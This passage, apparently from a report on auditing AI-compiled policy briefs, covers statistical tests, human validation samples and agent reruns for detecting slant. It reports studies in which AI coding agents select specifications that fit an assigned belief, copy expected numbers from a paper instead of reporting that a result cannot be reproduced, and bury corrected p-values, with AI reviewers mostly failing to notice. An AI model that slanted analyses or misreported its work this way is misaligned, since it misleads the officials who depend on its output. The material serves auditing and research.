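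Even the padding test would miss the simplest kind of slant, which changes every figure by the same percentage. Numbers follow Benford's law when the fractional parts of their base-10 logarithms are evenly spread between 0 and 1. If a compiling system inflates every figure by 10%, it adds 0.041 to every logarithm, so the fractional parts stay evenly spread and the inflated figures still fit the law. A wrong exchange rate or a generous growth assumption that the system applies throughout would therefore leave none of the traces that the Kenyan officials left by picking digits by hand.

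#### When a model makes up the numbers

Digit tests exploit a human weakness. In Caltech Magazine's *Tracing the Path of Corruption*, Ensminger says that people find it quite difficult to fake numbers that resemble true distributions. Language models may have a different weakness, a bias toward small digits. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that the digits in a large collection of training text closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often, and the models produced too many small digits. When Mistral-7B made a mistake, its first wrong digit followed the law even more closely.

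This suggests that a model's invented figures might pass a Benford test more readily than a person's. Shao and colleagues studied arithmetic errors by fairly small models, not invented figures, and a model asked to invent a budget may behave differently. Still, an auditor can't assume that tests designed around human habits will work on a model's figures.

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) built a detector for machine-made tables. They had GPT-4o write 976 research papers about language technology with fabricated results, and collected 1,012 real papers from the same field. The detector uses a language model to score separately how predictable a table's labels and numbers are. Fabricated tables tended to have ordinary labels but numbers that were odd for a table of that kind. They also had more repeated values, neater progressions and fewer decimals than real ones. Three doctoral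 students who tried to tell a sample of real and fabricated tables apart did only moderately better than guessing.

Huang and colleagues set the detector to wrongly flag about 5% of real papers. It then flagged 93% of the fabricated papers from GPT-4o, the model it had learned from, but only 22% of those from the newer GPT-5.2. If 20 out of 1,000 papers were fabricated with GPT-5.2, the detector would flag about 4 of them, along with 53 real papers. Huang and colleagues recommend using it to choose which papers to check by hand, and warn against treating a flag as proof of fabrication.

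In this experiment, all the machine-written papers were fabricated and all the human-written ones were treated as genuine, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize machine-written tables. This is a further problem for AI-compiled briefs, because the compiling system may write every table, including those with accurate numbers. The experiment gives no false alarm rate for accurate machine-written tables.

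#### Fabricators who know the tests

Someone who expects a Benford test can prepare for it. Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, studied this problem in customs declarations, where a trader may invent values whose first digits follow the law. They simulated datasets of 500 such values. The standard first-digit test, set to a 1% false alarm rate, flagged about 1% of the manipulated datasets, which is no better than chance.

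Barabesi and colleagues therefore designed tests that look at the digits after the first. One of their combined tests flagged between 8% and more than 99% of the manipulated datasets, depending on how the imaginary trader had generated the values. When the values were drawn evenly from a fixed range, as a person inventing them might plausibly do, it flagged about 56%. On 290 real values from one trader, the first digits looked normal (p of about 0.6), but the new tests gave p-values well below 0.01. Barabesi and colleagues treat this as a reason for customs officers to investigate, not as proof of manipulation, since lawful features of the trade could also produce it.

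The improved tests don't suit most briefs. When the researchers rounded honest values to two significant digits, the same combined test flagged every dataset. They provide a correction for rounding that makes the tests somewhat less powerful, but a brief that reports "12%", "£3,400" and "1.5 million" leaves out most of the digits the tests need.

Forensic checks on raw data also have limits. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) found that some AI-made datasets passed forensic analysis as authentic (*Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, JAMA Ophthalmology). Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that the data are real, and it doesn't show whether the compiling system chose them fairly.

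### Suspicious patterns of selection

The remaining tests assume the numbers are real and check whether some results seem to be missing from a set of estimates, such as the 25 heat pump studies. These tests come closest to what an auditor of slant wants.

A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its standard error. Small, imprecise studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the average, so the points form a funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the wide end will be empty. Egger's test turns this into a calculation. The auditor divides each estimate Yᵢ by its standard error SEᵢ and fits the line

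Yᵢ/SEᵢ = a + b × (1/SEᵢ)

In a symmetrical funnel, a is close to zero. It would be about 0.2 if the compiling system raised every estimate by 0.2 of its standard error, the same shift that earlier turned an uncertain result into a significant one. In principle, the test can therefore measure this kind of slant.

In practice 25 studies are too few. The standard error of a is at least 1/√25, or 0.2, so the slant is no larger than one standard error, and a 5% test would detect it at most about 17% of the time. The test can't run in the original example, because every study had the same standard error and the points therefore don't form a funnel. The test also misses a slant that is the same size in every study, because adding one percentage point to every estimate moves the whole funnel sideways without making it lopsided.

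A funnel plot may also be lopsided when no studies are missing. Small grant schemes might include home visits that a national scheme can't afford, and so might really work better. The small studies would then show larger effects.

The p-curve uses only the statistically significant results. If there is no real effect, the significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and .05, with a fifth of them between .04 and .05. If there is a real effect, most should be very small. For studies with an 80% chance of reaching significance, about 74% of the significant p-values will be below .01 and only about 3% between .04 and .05. A cluster of results just under .05 suggests that someone tried different analyses until one reached significance.

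But the p-curve ignores results that weren't significant, so it can't show whether the system left them out. A brief that cites eight strong studies in favour of grants and drops eight that found nothing would have a healthy p-curve. The method was made to test whether the remaining results in a literature reflect a real effect when disappointing ones are already missing, but an auditor of slant needs to know what is missing.

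A simpler test counts results on either side of a threshold. With no selection, about as many test statistics should fall just above the significance threshold of 1.96 as just below it. If 30 fell between 1.96 and 2.16 and only 10 between 1.76 and 1.96, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. The same reasoning works for other thresholds. Barabesi and colleagues note that consignments worth up to 150 euros are exempt from EU customs duty, so an unusually high number of declared values just below 150 is suspicious. This test also needs many results. If the 25 heat pump estimates were unslanted, we would expect only about one to have a test statistic between 1.76 and 2.16.

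Larger briefs would ease the shortage of numbers, but they wouldn't show whether journals or the compiling system left studies out. Suppose there are 40 studies of heat pump grants, including ten small ones that found no benefit. Journals might have rejected those ten, leaving the system to report all 30 it could find. Or journals might have published all 40, and the system dropped the ten. Both briefs would contain the same 30 estimates, with the same funnel plot, p-curve and bunching, so no calculation on the estimates can distinguish publication bias from slant that the system added.

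A minister might not care about the difference, since both briefs overstate the benefit of grants, but the auditor has to, because changing the system would fix only the second brief. If she can operate the system, she could rerun it many times to estimate how it selects studies. Otherwise she can collect the published studies herself and draw a second funnel plot. If only the brief's funnel is lopsided, the system is the more likely cause. If both are lopsided in the same way, the problem probably began with the journals. Either way, she needs a literature search at least as thorough as the one the system was supposed to do.

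## The view that a sample must be measured again

None of the tests on finished numbers has a reference point outside the brief. Economists who work with AI-labelled data see this as the central problem, and their solution is to have people measure a sample of the items again. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that without such a sample a researcher can't know how large a model's errors are or what pattern they follow. They used five GPT models and nine prompts to label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for the company, then related the labels to later share returns. The size of the estimated relationship, and sometimes its direction, depended on the model and prompt, and there was no way to tell from the labels which estimate to believe.

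The claim that only a reference sample shows direction is slightly too strong. Statcheck can show whether a reported p-value is too small or too large, but only because the correct p-value follows from other numbers in the same sentence. The effect of a grant on heat pump uptake doesn't follow from anything else in the brief, so someone has to check it against the source.

### The audit step by step

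Suppose the heat pump brief contains 400 figures taken from published studies. The auditor first writes a rule for choosing a figure when a study contains several, such as "the effect on all eligible households after 12 months". She also notes whether a higher value of each figure makes grants look better or worse. After the system has finished the brief, she picks figures at random, so that nobody can take extra care over the ones she will check. Her extractors then find each of these figures in the original study without seeing the brief.

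She subtracts their values from the brief's values and flips the sign wherever a higher value counts against grants. If s is the standard deviation of the signed errors and n is the number of items, the test statistic is

t = mean signed error / (s/√n)

With 100 items, a mean error of +0.3 points and a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 0.12 and t is 2.5. That is above the usual 5% threshold of about 2, so the errors lean towards grants.

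This audit can catch a system that keeps extracting the slightly higher of several published estimates. An ordinary check would pass each figure because it appears in the paper. Extractors who follow the rule will often choose a lower one, and the differences add up. Rereading a study is also far more precise than repeating it, since most of the signed errors should be zero.

The auditor can sample the most important figures more heavily if she knows each figure's chance of selection and weights the results to account for it. But she can't pick the figures that look suspicious and treat their average error as the average for the whole brief.

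Social scientists often skip this kind of audit or do it in a way that hides the direction of the errors. In eight leading journals, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, found 27 papers that used language models as measuring instruments. The papers contained 50 measurement tasks, and for eight of these the researchers reported no validation. Where researchers did compare the model with a reference, they mostly reported percent agreement or a correlation, neither of which shows slant. For example, a system that puts unemployment 0.3 points too high in every region has a perfect correlation with the true figures.

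The sample must also be new to the people who built the system. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies that tested language models on tasks such as screening articles and extracting data. For 99.8% of the 440 tasks, the studies' researchers did not report locking the test set before adjusting prompts. Anyone who adjusts a prompt until it does well on the test items will underestimate its errors on other items.

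### How many items to measure

A 5% test flags a mean signed error that is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of a flag, the true mean has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, which makes 2.8 in total. If the slant is d standard deviations of the signed errors, the auditor therefore needs

n = (2.8/d)² = 7.84/d²

Detecting a slant of 0.5 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 32 items, a slant of 0.2 takes 196, and a slant of 0.1 takes 784. The size of the whole dataset hardly matters if it is large. Desai and colleagues mention a case in which researchers checked 50 posts out of 68,000. With 80% power, 50 items can detect only slants of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, whether they come from 68,000 posts or from 5,000. They can also miss rare categories, since a category that covers 1% of posts has a 60% chance of not appearing in the sample.

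The auditor can sample fewer items from a small brief, because each one is a larger part of the whole. If the formula gives n and the brief has N items, she needs about nN/(n + N). For a slant of 0.2 standard deviations in a brief with 400 figures, that is 132 instead of 196. If the brief has only 25 estimates, she should have all of them extracted again. She then knows the brief's mean signed error exactly, apart from the extractors' own mistakes, but she can learn less from 25 items about how the system will behave next time.

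Many items in a brief are simply right or wrong, and of these, only the wrong ones can reveal a slant. To show that errors split 60 to 40 rather than evenly, with the same significance level and power, the auditor needs about 194 errors. If 5% of items are wrong, she has to check about 3,900 items to find that many. An 80 to 20 split takes only about 20 errors, or 400 items. An auditor must therefore check many items to detect slant in a very accurate system, though such a system also has less room for slant. With 5% of items wrong and a 60 to 40 split, the excess of errors on one side is 1% of all items.

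*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports an experiment to find the minimum sample size. Five open models marked student essays from three collections, and the researchers calculated the mean signed error against human scores. They started with five essays and added five at a time, resampling the errors 10,000 times at each step to get a 95% interval for the mean. They stopped when the interval excluded zero.

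They found a bias in 198 of 200 combinations of model, writing trait, prompt and part of the data. The median sample needed to detect a bias was five or ten essays, depending on the collection, and the largest was 1,460. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, marked the grammar of English learners about a point too low on a five-point scale, and five essays were enough to detect it.

These numbers are lower than the formula's. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's overall scores for one set of essays were 0.39 points too low on average. The published spreads and agreement scores imply that the signed errors had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the formula gives a sample of about 33 essays, but Kucia and colleagues needed only 20. With a detailed prompt, the bias shrank to 0.05 points and the formula gives roughly 2,300 essays. Kucia and colleagues needed 515 in one part of the collection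 and 1,460 in the other.

The gap arises because someone who tests after every five essays and stops at the first positive result has another chance of a false positive with each test. Even the first test is too lenient, because the interval always excludes zero when all five errors have the same sign. This happens about 6% of the time with an unbiased scorer whose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative. An auditor should therefore fix the sample size in advance.

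An average near zero can hide a slant, as with the exaggerated tone in company disclosures. The same model's scores were almost always less spread out than the human scores, which would happen if it overrated weak essays and underrated strong ones. A system that scored evidence this way could have a mean error of zero and still favour the side with the weaker studies.

### How an accurate labeller slants a statistic

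An auditor who knows a system's miss rate and false alarm rate can correct the share the system reports. Suppose a system labels 5,000 letters from householders, 10% of which describe a faulty installation. It recognises 90% of the letters about faulty installations (its sensitivity, or one minus the miss rate) and correctly passes over 95% of the others (its specificity, or one minus the false alarm rate). It labels 94.5% of all letters correctly but reports a share of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%, which is more than a third too high.

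The earlier formula for labelling errors links the reported share, q, to the true share, p. Solving it for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected share here is 0.085/0.85, or 10%. In practice the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from letters that people have read, and those estimates have errors too. If she measures specificity on 100 letters that describe no fault, the corrected share has a standard error of about 2.3 points, even if she knows the sensitivity exactly. The 95% interval runs from about 5.5% to 14.5%, which includes the uncorrected figure.

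Error rates may also differ between groups. If specificity is 95% in one region and 98% in another, two regions with the same true share of 10% will have measured shares of 13.5% and 10.8%. A minister could easily mistake this for a real difference in the quality of installers. Ludwig and colleagues stress that an accurate model can still produce a biased comparison, because the bias depends on whether the model's errors are related to the variable the researcher is studying.

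### What a few hundred human labels can repair

To correct a share, Ludwig and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean signed error in the auditor's sample from the share that the system reports for all the letters. If the system overstates faults by 3.5 points in the sample, 13.5% becomes 10%. For a comparison between regions, the auditor estimates how the error differs between regions and subtracts that difference from the reported gap.

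The method has two main conditions. The researcher must have a way of measuring the item that she trusts, even if it is impractical to use on all her data, and she must apply it to a random sample of that data. A supplier's test on medical abstracts therefore can't correct a brief on heat pumps.

Ludwig and colleagues tried the method on descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, which trained annotators had sorted into policy areas. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, had GPT models label them, and revealed the human labels for only 250. They then estimated relationships such as whether Democrats sponsor more health bills. Most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased, while the corrected ones were close to unbiased and their 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time. Using only 125 human labels gave similar results.

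Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, are less optimistic. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. One was whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. When the human labels showed no significant difference, the uncorrected model labels showed one 30 to 38% of the time, although a test at the 5% significance level should do so only 5% of the time. High accuracy was weak protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, a configuration with an accuracy score of 93% had a 50% risk of producing one.

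Using a hundred human labels alone, without any AI labels, reduced false positives to about 10%. One correction method that combined them with the AI labels reached the intended 5%. But the corrected analyses missed many more real differences, with a miss rate up to 60 percentage points higher than when researchers simply mixed human and AI labels. Small human samples have the same weakness. With 50 texts in each of two groups, and shares near one half, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the gap is at least about 28 points. A hundred labels are therefore much more useful for keeping a ministry from acting on a false difference than for helping it notice a real one.

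The two teams disagree about whether the AI labels are worth keeping once people have labelled a sample. Baumann and colleagues found that, with 1,000 human labels, using only those labels worked best on average. Ludwig and colleagues found that corrected AI estimates were always more precise on average than the human sample alone. The teams used different measures, with Baumann's counting wrong conclusions about statistical significance and Ludwig's measuring the size of the errors.

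The benefit of correction also depends on how accurate the AI's labels are. If people label 250 of the householders' letters, an estimate of the share of faults from those labels alone has a standard error of 1.9 points. Using those labels to correct the output of the system above reduces the error to about 1.5 points. If the system had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%, the same correction would raise the error to about 2.5 points, and the auditor would do better to use the human labels alone. More refined methods avoid some of this loss by giving poor AI labels less weight. Sorting bills by topic is probably one of the easier tasks for a model, and many of the models that Baumann and colleagues tested were small, so both results could be right for their own material.

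### Published reviews as the reference

Systematic reviewers already have a large stock of careful human work to compare AI output with. Polzak (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, describes a benchmark built from 100 reviews. Each model received the studies that the reviewers had used, so its errors could not come from a poor search. It had to choose one of five answers: the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, the data were insufficient, or the effect was uncertain.

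The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62% of the questions. Newer models may do better. The questions were also hard for people, as three outside clinicians who spent about ten minutes on each averaged 72%. The pattern of errors matters more for slant than these scores do. Even the better models rarely answered that an effect was uncertain when the reviewers had, and they often confused "uncertain" with "no difference". In a brief for a ministry, this error would present a treatment as making no difference when nobody knows whether it does.

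A check against the source can miss a wrong conclusion. Every model gave the wrong answer when asked whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue, based on a single trial in people with Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly in the group that took the drug and fell by less, not significantly, in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug works, but the reviewers compared the two improvements and found no difference. Someone checking the model's answer against the trial's abstract would have found every statement supported.

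The organisations that publish such reviews have started to write rules for AI. In a joint statement, Cochrane and three similar bodies backed a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), according to Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*. Guidance released in March 2026, which Cochrane partly reproduces, sorts uses of AI into five categories, from acceptable to unacceptable. One category comes close to the econometricians' position, because reviewers may rely on AI output only if they have tested the tool within the review itself and found it good enough, for example as good as a person.

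The guidance also accepts using AI agents to search the literature for an early sense of a topic, but advises against using them for formal evidence retrieval. A ministry that uses an agent's search results as the evidence base for a decision goes against that advice.

Cochrane is also running its own test. It chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and aimed to have results in the latter part of 2026. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes a design in which articles are screened and data extracted by people without AI, people with AI, and fully automated tools, across 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Gartlehner declares no personal interest but discloses that RTI International, one of his institutions, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024.

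The researchers will drop a screening tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the eligible studies, or if the top of its 95% interval is below 95%. A tool that found 36 of 40 eligible studies would pass both tests, even if all four missing studies were unfavourable to the treatment. They also plan to record how errors affect the pooled results and the ratings of certainty. An auditor of slant would learn more from those records than from the accuracy rates, if the records include the direction of each change.

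### When the people are wrong too

Human extractors make many mistakes. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares an AI workflow called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. On 4,495 data points from seven reviews, otto-SR was 93.1% accurate and the researchers 79.7%. Accuracy was measured against the original reviews' data, which adjudicators had corrected without knowing where each value came from.

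An auditor who checked a system this good against one such person would mostly find the person's errors. If the two err independently and never make the same mistake, they disagree on about 26% of items. The person alone is wrong in about 73% of those disagreements and the system alone in about 21%, so the raw disagreement rate would make the system look much less accurate than it is.

Human noise does less damage to a test for slant, because it tends to cancel. It does make the test weaker. If the extractors' errors are independent of the system's and just as variable, the variance of the signed errors doubles, and so does the number of items the auditor needs. A consistent human lean is worse, because it enters the result directly:

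expected mean signed error = slant of the brief − slant of the reference

If the system and the extractors both overstate the effect of grants by half a point, the audit will not detect the error. This could happen if both take the figure from the abstract, where researchers tend to put their best result. If only the extractors are biased, a fair brief will appear slanted.

Having two people extract each item independently, and a third settle disagreements, removes many careless errors but not a lean that all three share. Baumann and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they discarded texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as free of error. They acknowledge that annotators have biases and that changing the guidelines can shift labels substantially.

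In *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) ask why people's labels should be the reference if people err this much. They answer that even detailed labelling rules don't determine what a model will do. When GPT, Claude and Gemini models rated the tone of speeches on immigration in the US Congress, the estimated gap between the parties depended on the model and the prompt.

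That answer is only partly convincing, since the choice of annotators matters as well. Their practical advice is stronger. Because the sample can be small, the researcher can hire experts, write careful rules and take time to settle hard cases, which she could never do for the whole dataset. But even the best experts may disagree on contested questions, such as whether a speech is hostile to immigrants.

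Checkers can also lose their independence by looking at the AI's answer first. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. A checker who sees "4.1 points" in the brief and finds 4.1 in the paper may never notice that the main estimate was 3.2. The RAISE guidance has a category called "human verification required", in which a person reads the AI's output and corrects it. This is a sensible way to improve a brief, but the number of corrections is a poor measure of its slant. If checkers accept 70% of the errors, a system that gets 5% of items wrong will appear to get only 1.5% wrong. The auditor then needs about 12,900 items, instead of 3,900, to find the 194 errors needed to detect a 60 to 40 split. If checkers more readily accept errors that suit their own views, the direction of slant she measures will be wrong too.

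### Studies that the sample cannot contain

A sample drawn from the brief contains only what the system included. If the system left out ten good studies that found no benefit from grants, blind extraction of every remaining figure could still give a mean signed error of zero.

Sampling the records that the system rejected would not reliably reveal wrongly excluded studies, because eligible studies are too rare among them. When the otto-SR team used their workflow to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, it screened 146,276 citations and found 114 eligible studies. If a system wrongly rejected 50 eligible studies from a set that size, a random sample of 1,000 rejected records would have about a 29% chance of including any of them. The sample also can't include studies that the original search missed.

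The auditor therefore needs a new search, with its own search terms and preferably other databases. The people who screen the results shouldn't know which studies the system chose. They should use a study's question and methods to judge whether it is eligible, with the findings hidden, so that their own views on grants can't affect the decision. The auditor then compares the eligible studies in the brief with those missing from it.

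Suppose the brief includes 25 studies, 20 of them favourable, and the fresh search finds 15 more, 5 of them favourable. If the system had picked 25 of these 40 studies at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. The auditor could conclude that the selection leans towards favourable studies, but she would still have to check whether those studies were of higher quality or easier to find.

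A second search can find many more studies than the first. The original Cochrane reviews included 64 studies, while otto-SR found 114, though some of the additional studies may have been too recent for the original reviews. After two people checked the data, the new analyses made the results of two reviews statistically significant and removed significance from one. Even respected expert reviews can therefore be an incomplete reference for what a brief left out.

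People also miss studies when they do a fresh search. In the screening part of the otto-SR tests, the human researchers found 81.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 96.7% for the AI workflow. Two people who screen independently, and keep any study that either of them accepts, would miss about 3% if their mistakes were unrelated, but both are likely to miss studies with vague abstracts. Nesta estimated that a rigorous review could take up to 1,000 hours, and a full search with double screening would bring back much of the labour that the ministry bought the system to avoid.

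## The view that the analysis must be rerun

An auditor could extract every figure again, repeat the literature search and find no errors in a brief that is still slanted. Suppose a ministry gives the compiling system its own records of heat pump grants and asks how much the grants raised uptake. Comparing uptake before and after the grant gives an increase of 4 percentage points, while comparing regions with and without the grant gives 1 point. An economist could defend either method. If the system reports only the 4-point estimate, the data, arithmetic and method are all defensible, but the brief is slanted towards grants if the system chooses the method that favours them every time.

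On this view, the auditor has to look at the analyses the system could have reported but didn't. Rerunning the submitted code won't help, because the code for the before-and-after comparison will print 4 points every time.

### Running the same code again

Repeating a calculation catches copying errors and broken code, and AI agents have become good at it. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave the data and code behind 54 papers to two coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. Claude Code got 93.4% of 221 tasks right. Codex got 62.1%, partly because it often failed to get old code running. Apart from ten tasks with missing data or code, the researchers had kept only results they could reproduce themselves, so the rates measure how well the agents performed, not how reliable social science is.

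In those ten tasks the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Both agents gave that answer every time when they had only the data and code. When the researchers added the published paper, Claude Code's score fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents sometimes took the expected number from the paper instead of reporting the gap. A prompt to select results that closely matched the paper lowered Codex's score further, to 60%, while Claude Code scored 70%, no worse than with the paper alone. Ten tasks with three runs each give only rough percentages, but an auditor who asks an agent to rerun an analysis would be wise not to show it the brief.

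Anyone who reruns the analysis also needs the code. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* describes an attempt to have two agents, Claude Code and Codex, reproduce 72 coefficients from an older study of immigration and social policy. Both agents matched the published figures when they had the original code, but almost never did when they had only a description of the methods. With only the description, Claude Code still got the sign and significance right in 69% of cases, and Codex in 78%.

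### Opposite answers from the same data

The experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which a stated belief shifted agents' conclusions, shows how much respectable analyses can differ. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

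For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one belief and 20 received the opposite belief. The agents were otherwise identical, with the same model, data and budget. Every prompt asked for a rigorous analysis, and none asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten specifications per round for ten rounds, looking at the results between rounds. It then picked one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

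The two camps reported different answers on all four questions. On immigration, the researchers could compare the agents with people, because George Borjas and Nate Breznau had studied 42 human teams with known views that analysed the same surveys. The human teams estimated how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share rises by one percentage point, and the estimates of the pro-immigration and anti-immigration camps differed by 2.8 points on average. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, 72% of the human gap.

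The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link with welfare attitudes. The agents' camps still differed by 0.8 points, so this gap must come from the agents' choices.

The logs show how the gap arose. In the first round, the camps' average estimates were almost the same. They diverged as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and the gap widened again when each agent picked its main finding. The measure of immigration mattered most. Specifications using the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) mostly indicated that immigration lowers support for welfare, while those using the flow of new arrivals tended to indicate the opposite. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flow measures. A reader who saw only the final report would have no reason to object to either measure.

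An AI reviewer from a different company than the analyst passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between the camps. People with doctoral-level statistical training reviewed 40 of the reports, three people to each, and a majority of the three passed 31 of them (78%). Both kinds of reviewer read a structured summary of the method that gave about as much detail as a published paper.

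These pass rates are weaker evidence of quality than they look. Another AI agent had already repaired errors in the reports before the review. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another, and the AI verdict matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time. More importantly for an auditor, the reviews do show that a reader of the method summary can't tell which way the analyst leaned.

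*Inference after coding agents* reran the immigration test with three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original model, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one, much as before. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

An instruction to look for support for a hypothesis affects an AI analyst's conclusions more than a stated opinion about whether the hypothesis is plausible. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models, all now dated. The data covered red cards in football, a trial of AI help for programmers, and US election surveys. Every analyst had to estimate the same quantity, so the results could not differ because analysts were answering different questions.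 The five prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging a search for specifications that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those two prompts, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, and 67% of runs passed. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the strongest prompt and 23% with the neutral prompt, so it removed many of the worst analyses. The prompts still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed.

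### Ranking a result among its alternatives

If a reviewer can't find the slant by reading one analysis, an auditor can compare that analysis with many others. Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the m-value, short for multiverse value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme in fresh data with no real effect, for a fixed analysis. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. For a reported result t,

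m = 2 × the smaller of (share of plausible analyses with results ≤ t) and (share with results ≥ t)

A small m means that few other plausible analyses give a result so far out on that side.

To estimate the shares, the researchers use a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes personas for analysts who favour one answer, favour the other, or have no stated view. Several agents with each persona analyse the data and log every specification they try, including those they discard. Other agents repair and review the specifications, and the auditor ranks the reported result among the results of those that pass. For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed. The whole set cost about $100.

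Suppose the heat pump brief reports an effect with a z of 2.5, and agents produce 2,000 acceptable specifications from the same grant records. If 60 of them have a z of 2.5 or more, the upper share is 3% and m is 0.06. The brief's result would be high, but not quite among the most extreme 5%.

One human team in the immigration study reported a z of −12.2, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual standard. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' specifications gave a result that negative. The middle 95% of the agents' z values ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and acceptable analyses of these data could therefore support a strong negative effect, a positive effect or no clear effect.

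Of 897 analyses by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from picking at random among the agents' specifications. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human analyses and 16.7% among the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It might also reflect a difference in method, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried.

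A single m-value can miss a mild but constant slant. If a system always reported an analysis at the 65th percentile in favour of grants, each result would have an m-value of 0.7 and look ordinary. An auditor could look for such a slant by averaging the percentiles over many results. Without slant, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 29. For 20 independent results, the mean has a standard error of about 6.5, so an average of 65 would lie 2.3 standard errors above 50. Results from the same dataset aren't independent, so they would provide weaker evidence.

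The ranking also depends on which analyses go into the comparison. *Inference after coding agents* gives the example of adding an extremely anti-immigration persona, which would produce more negative estimates and make a very negative report look normal. Miao and colleagues accept that the number depends on the personas, prompts and software, and recommend publishing these alongside it. When they rebuilt the comparison with a different company's agent, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses.

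### Replaying the agent on altered data

A different kind of rerun keeps the agent and its prompt the same and changes the data. *Inference after coding agents* develops this method for agents that look at their results before deciding what to report. The economists simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of the nine outcomes measured. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured the outcomes at two dates. They asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. A sound test of an analysis chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time.

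| Agent | Reports with a significant finding | Of these, opening gives no concrete reason for doubt | Of these, opening gives a corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 10% |

Most of the reports with significant findings corrected for the number of tests in the text, but a minister who read only the opening would rarely see the corrected figure. The corrections were also inconsistent. In a separate analysis of minimum wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the economists ran the same agent on parts of those data, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194.

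The agents were asked for a compelling finding, so it is fair to object that they would naturally supply one. The experiment doesn't show what happens with a neutral question. But people who commission briefs often want a striking result, and the agents were also told to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

#### The correction

Suppose the agent reports analysis q with a p-value of u. If there is no real effect and the test is sound, q gives a p-value of u or less in a share u of all datasets. The reader, however, sees q only when the agent chooses it. By Bayes' rule,

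P(p ≤ u, given that the agent chose q) = u × P(agent chooses q, given p ≤ u) / P(agent chooses q)

The fraction on the right is the selection multiplier, written λ. It is the agent's chance of choosing the analysis when the result looks at least this good, divided by its chance of choosing it overall. So

corrected p = λ × u

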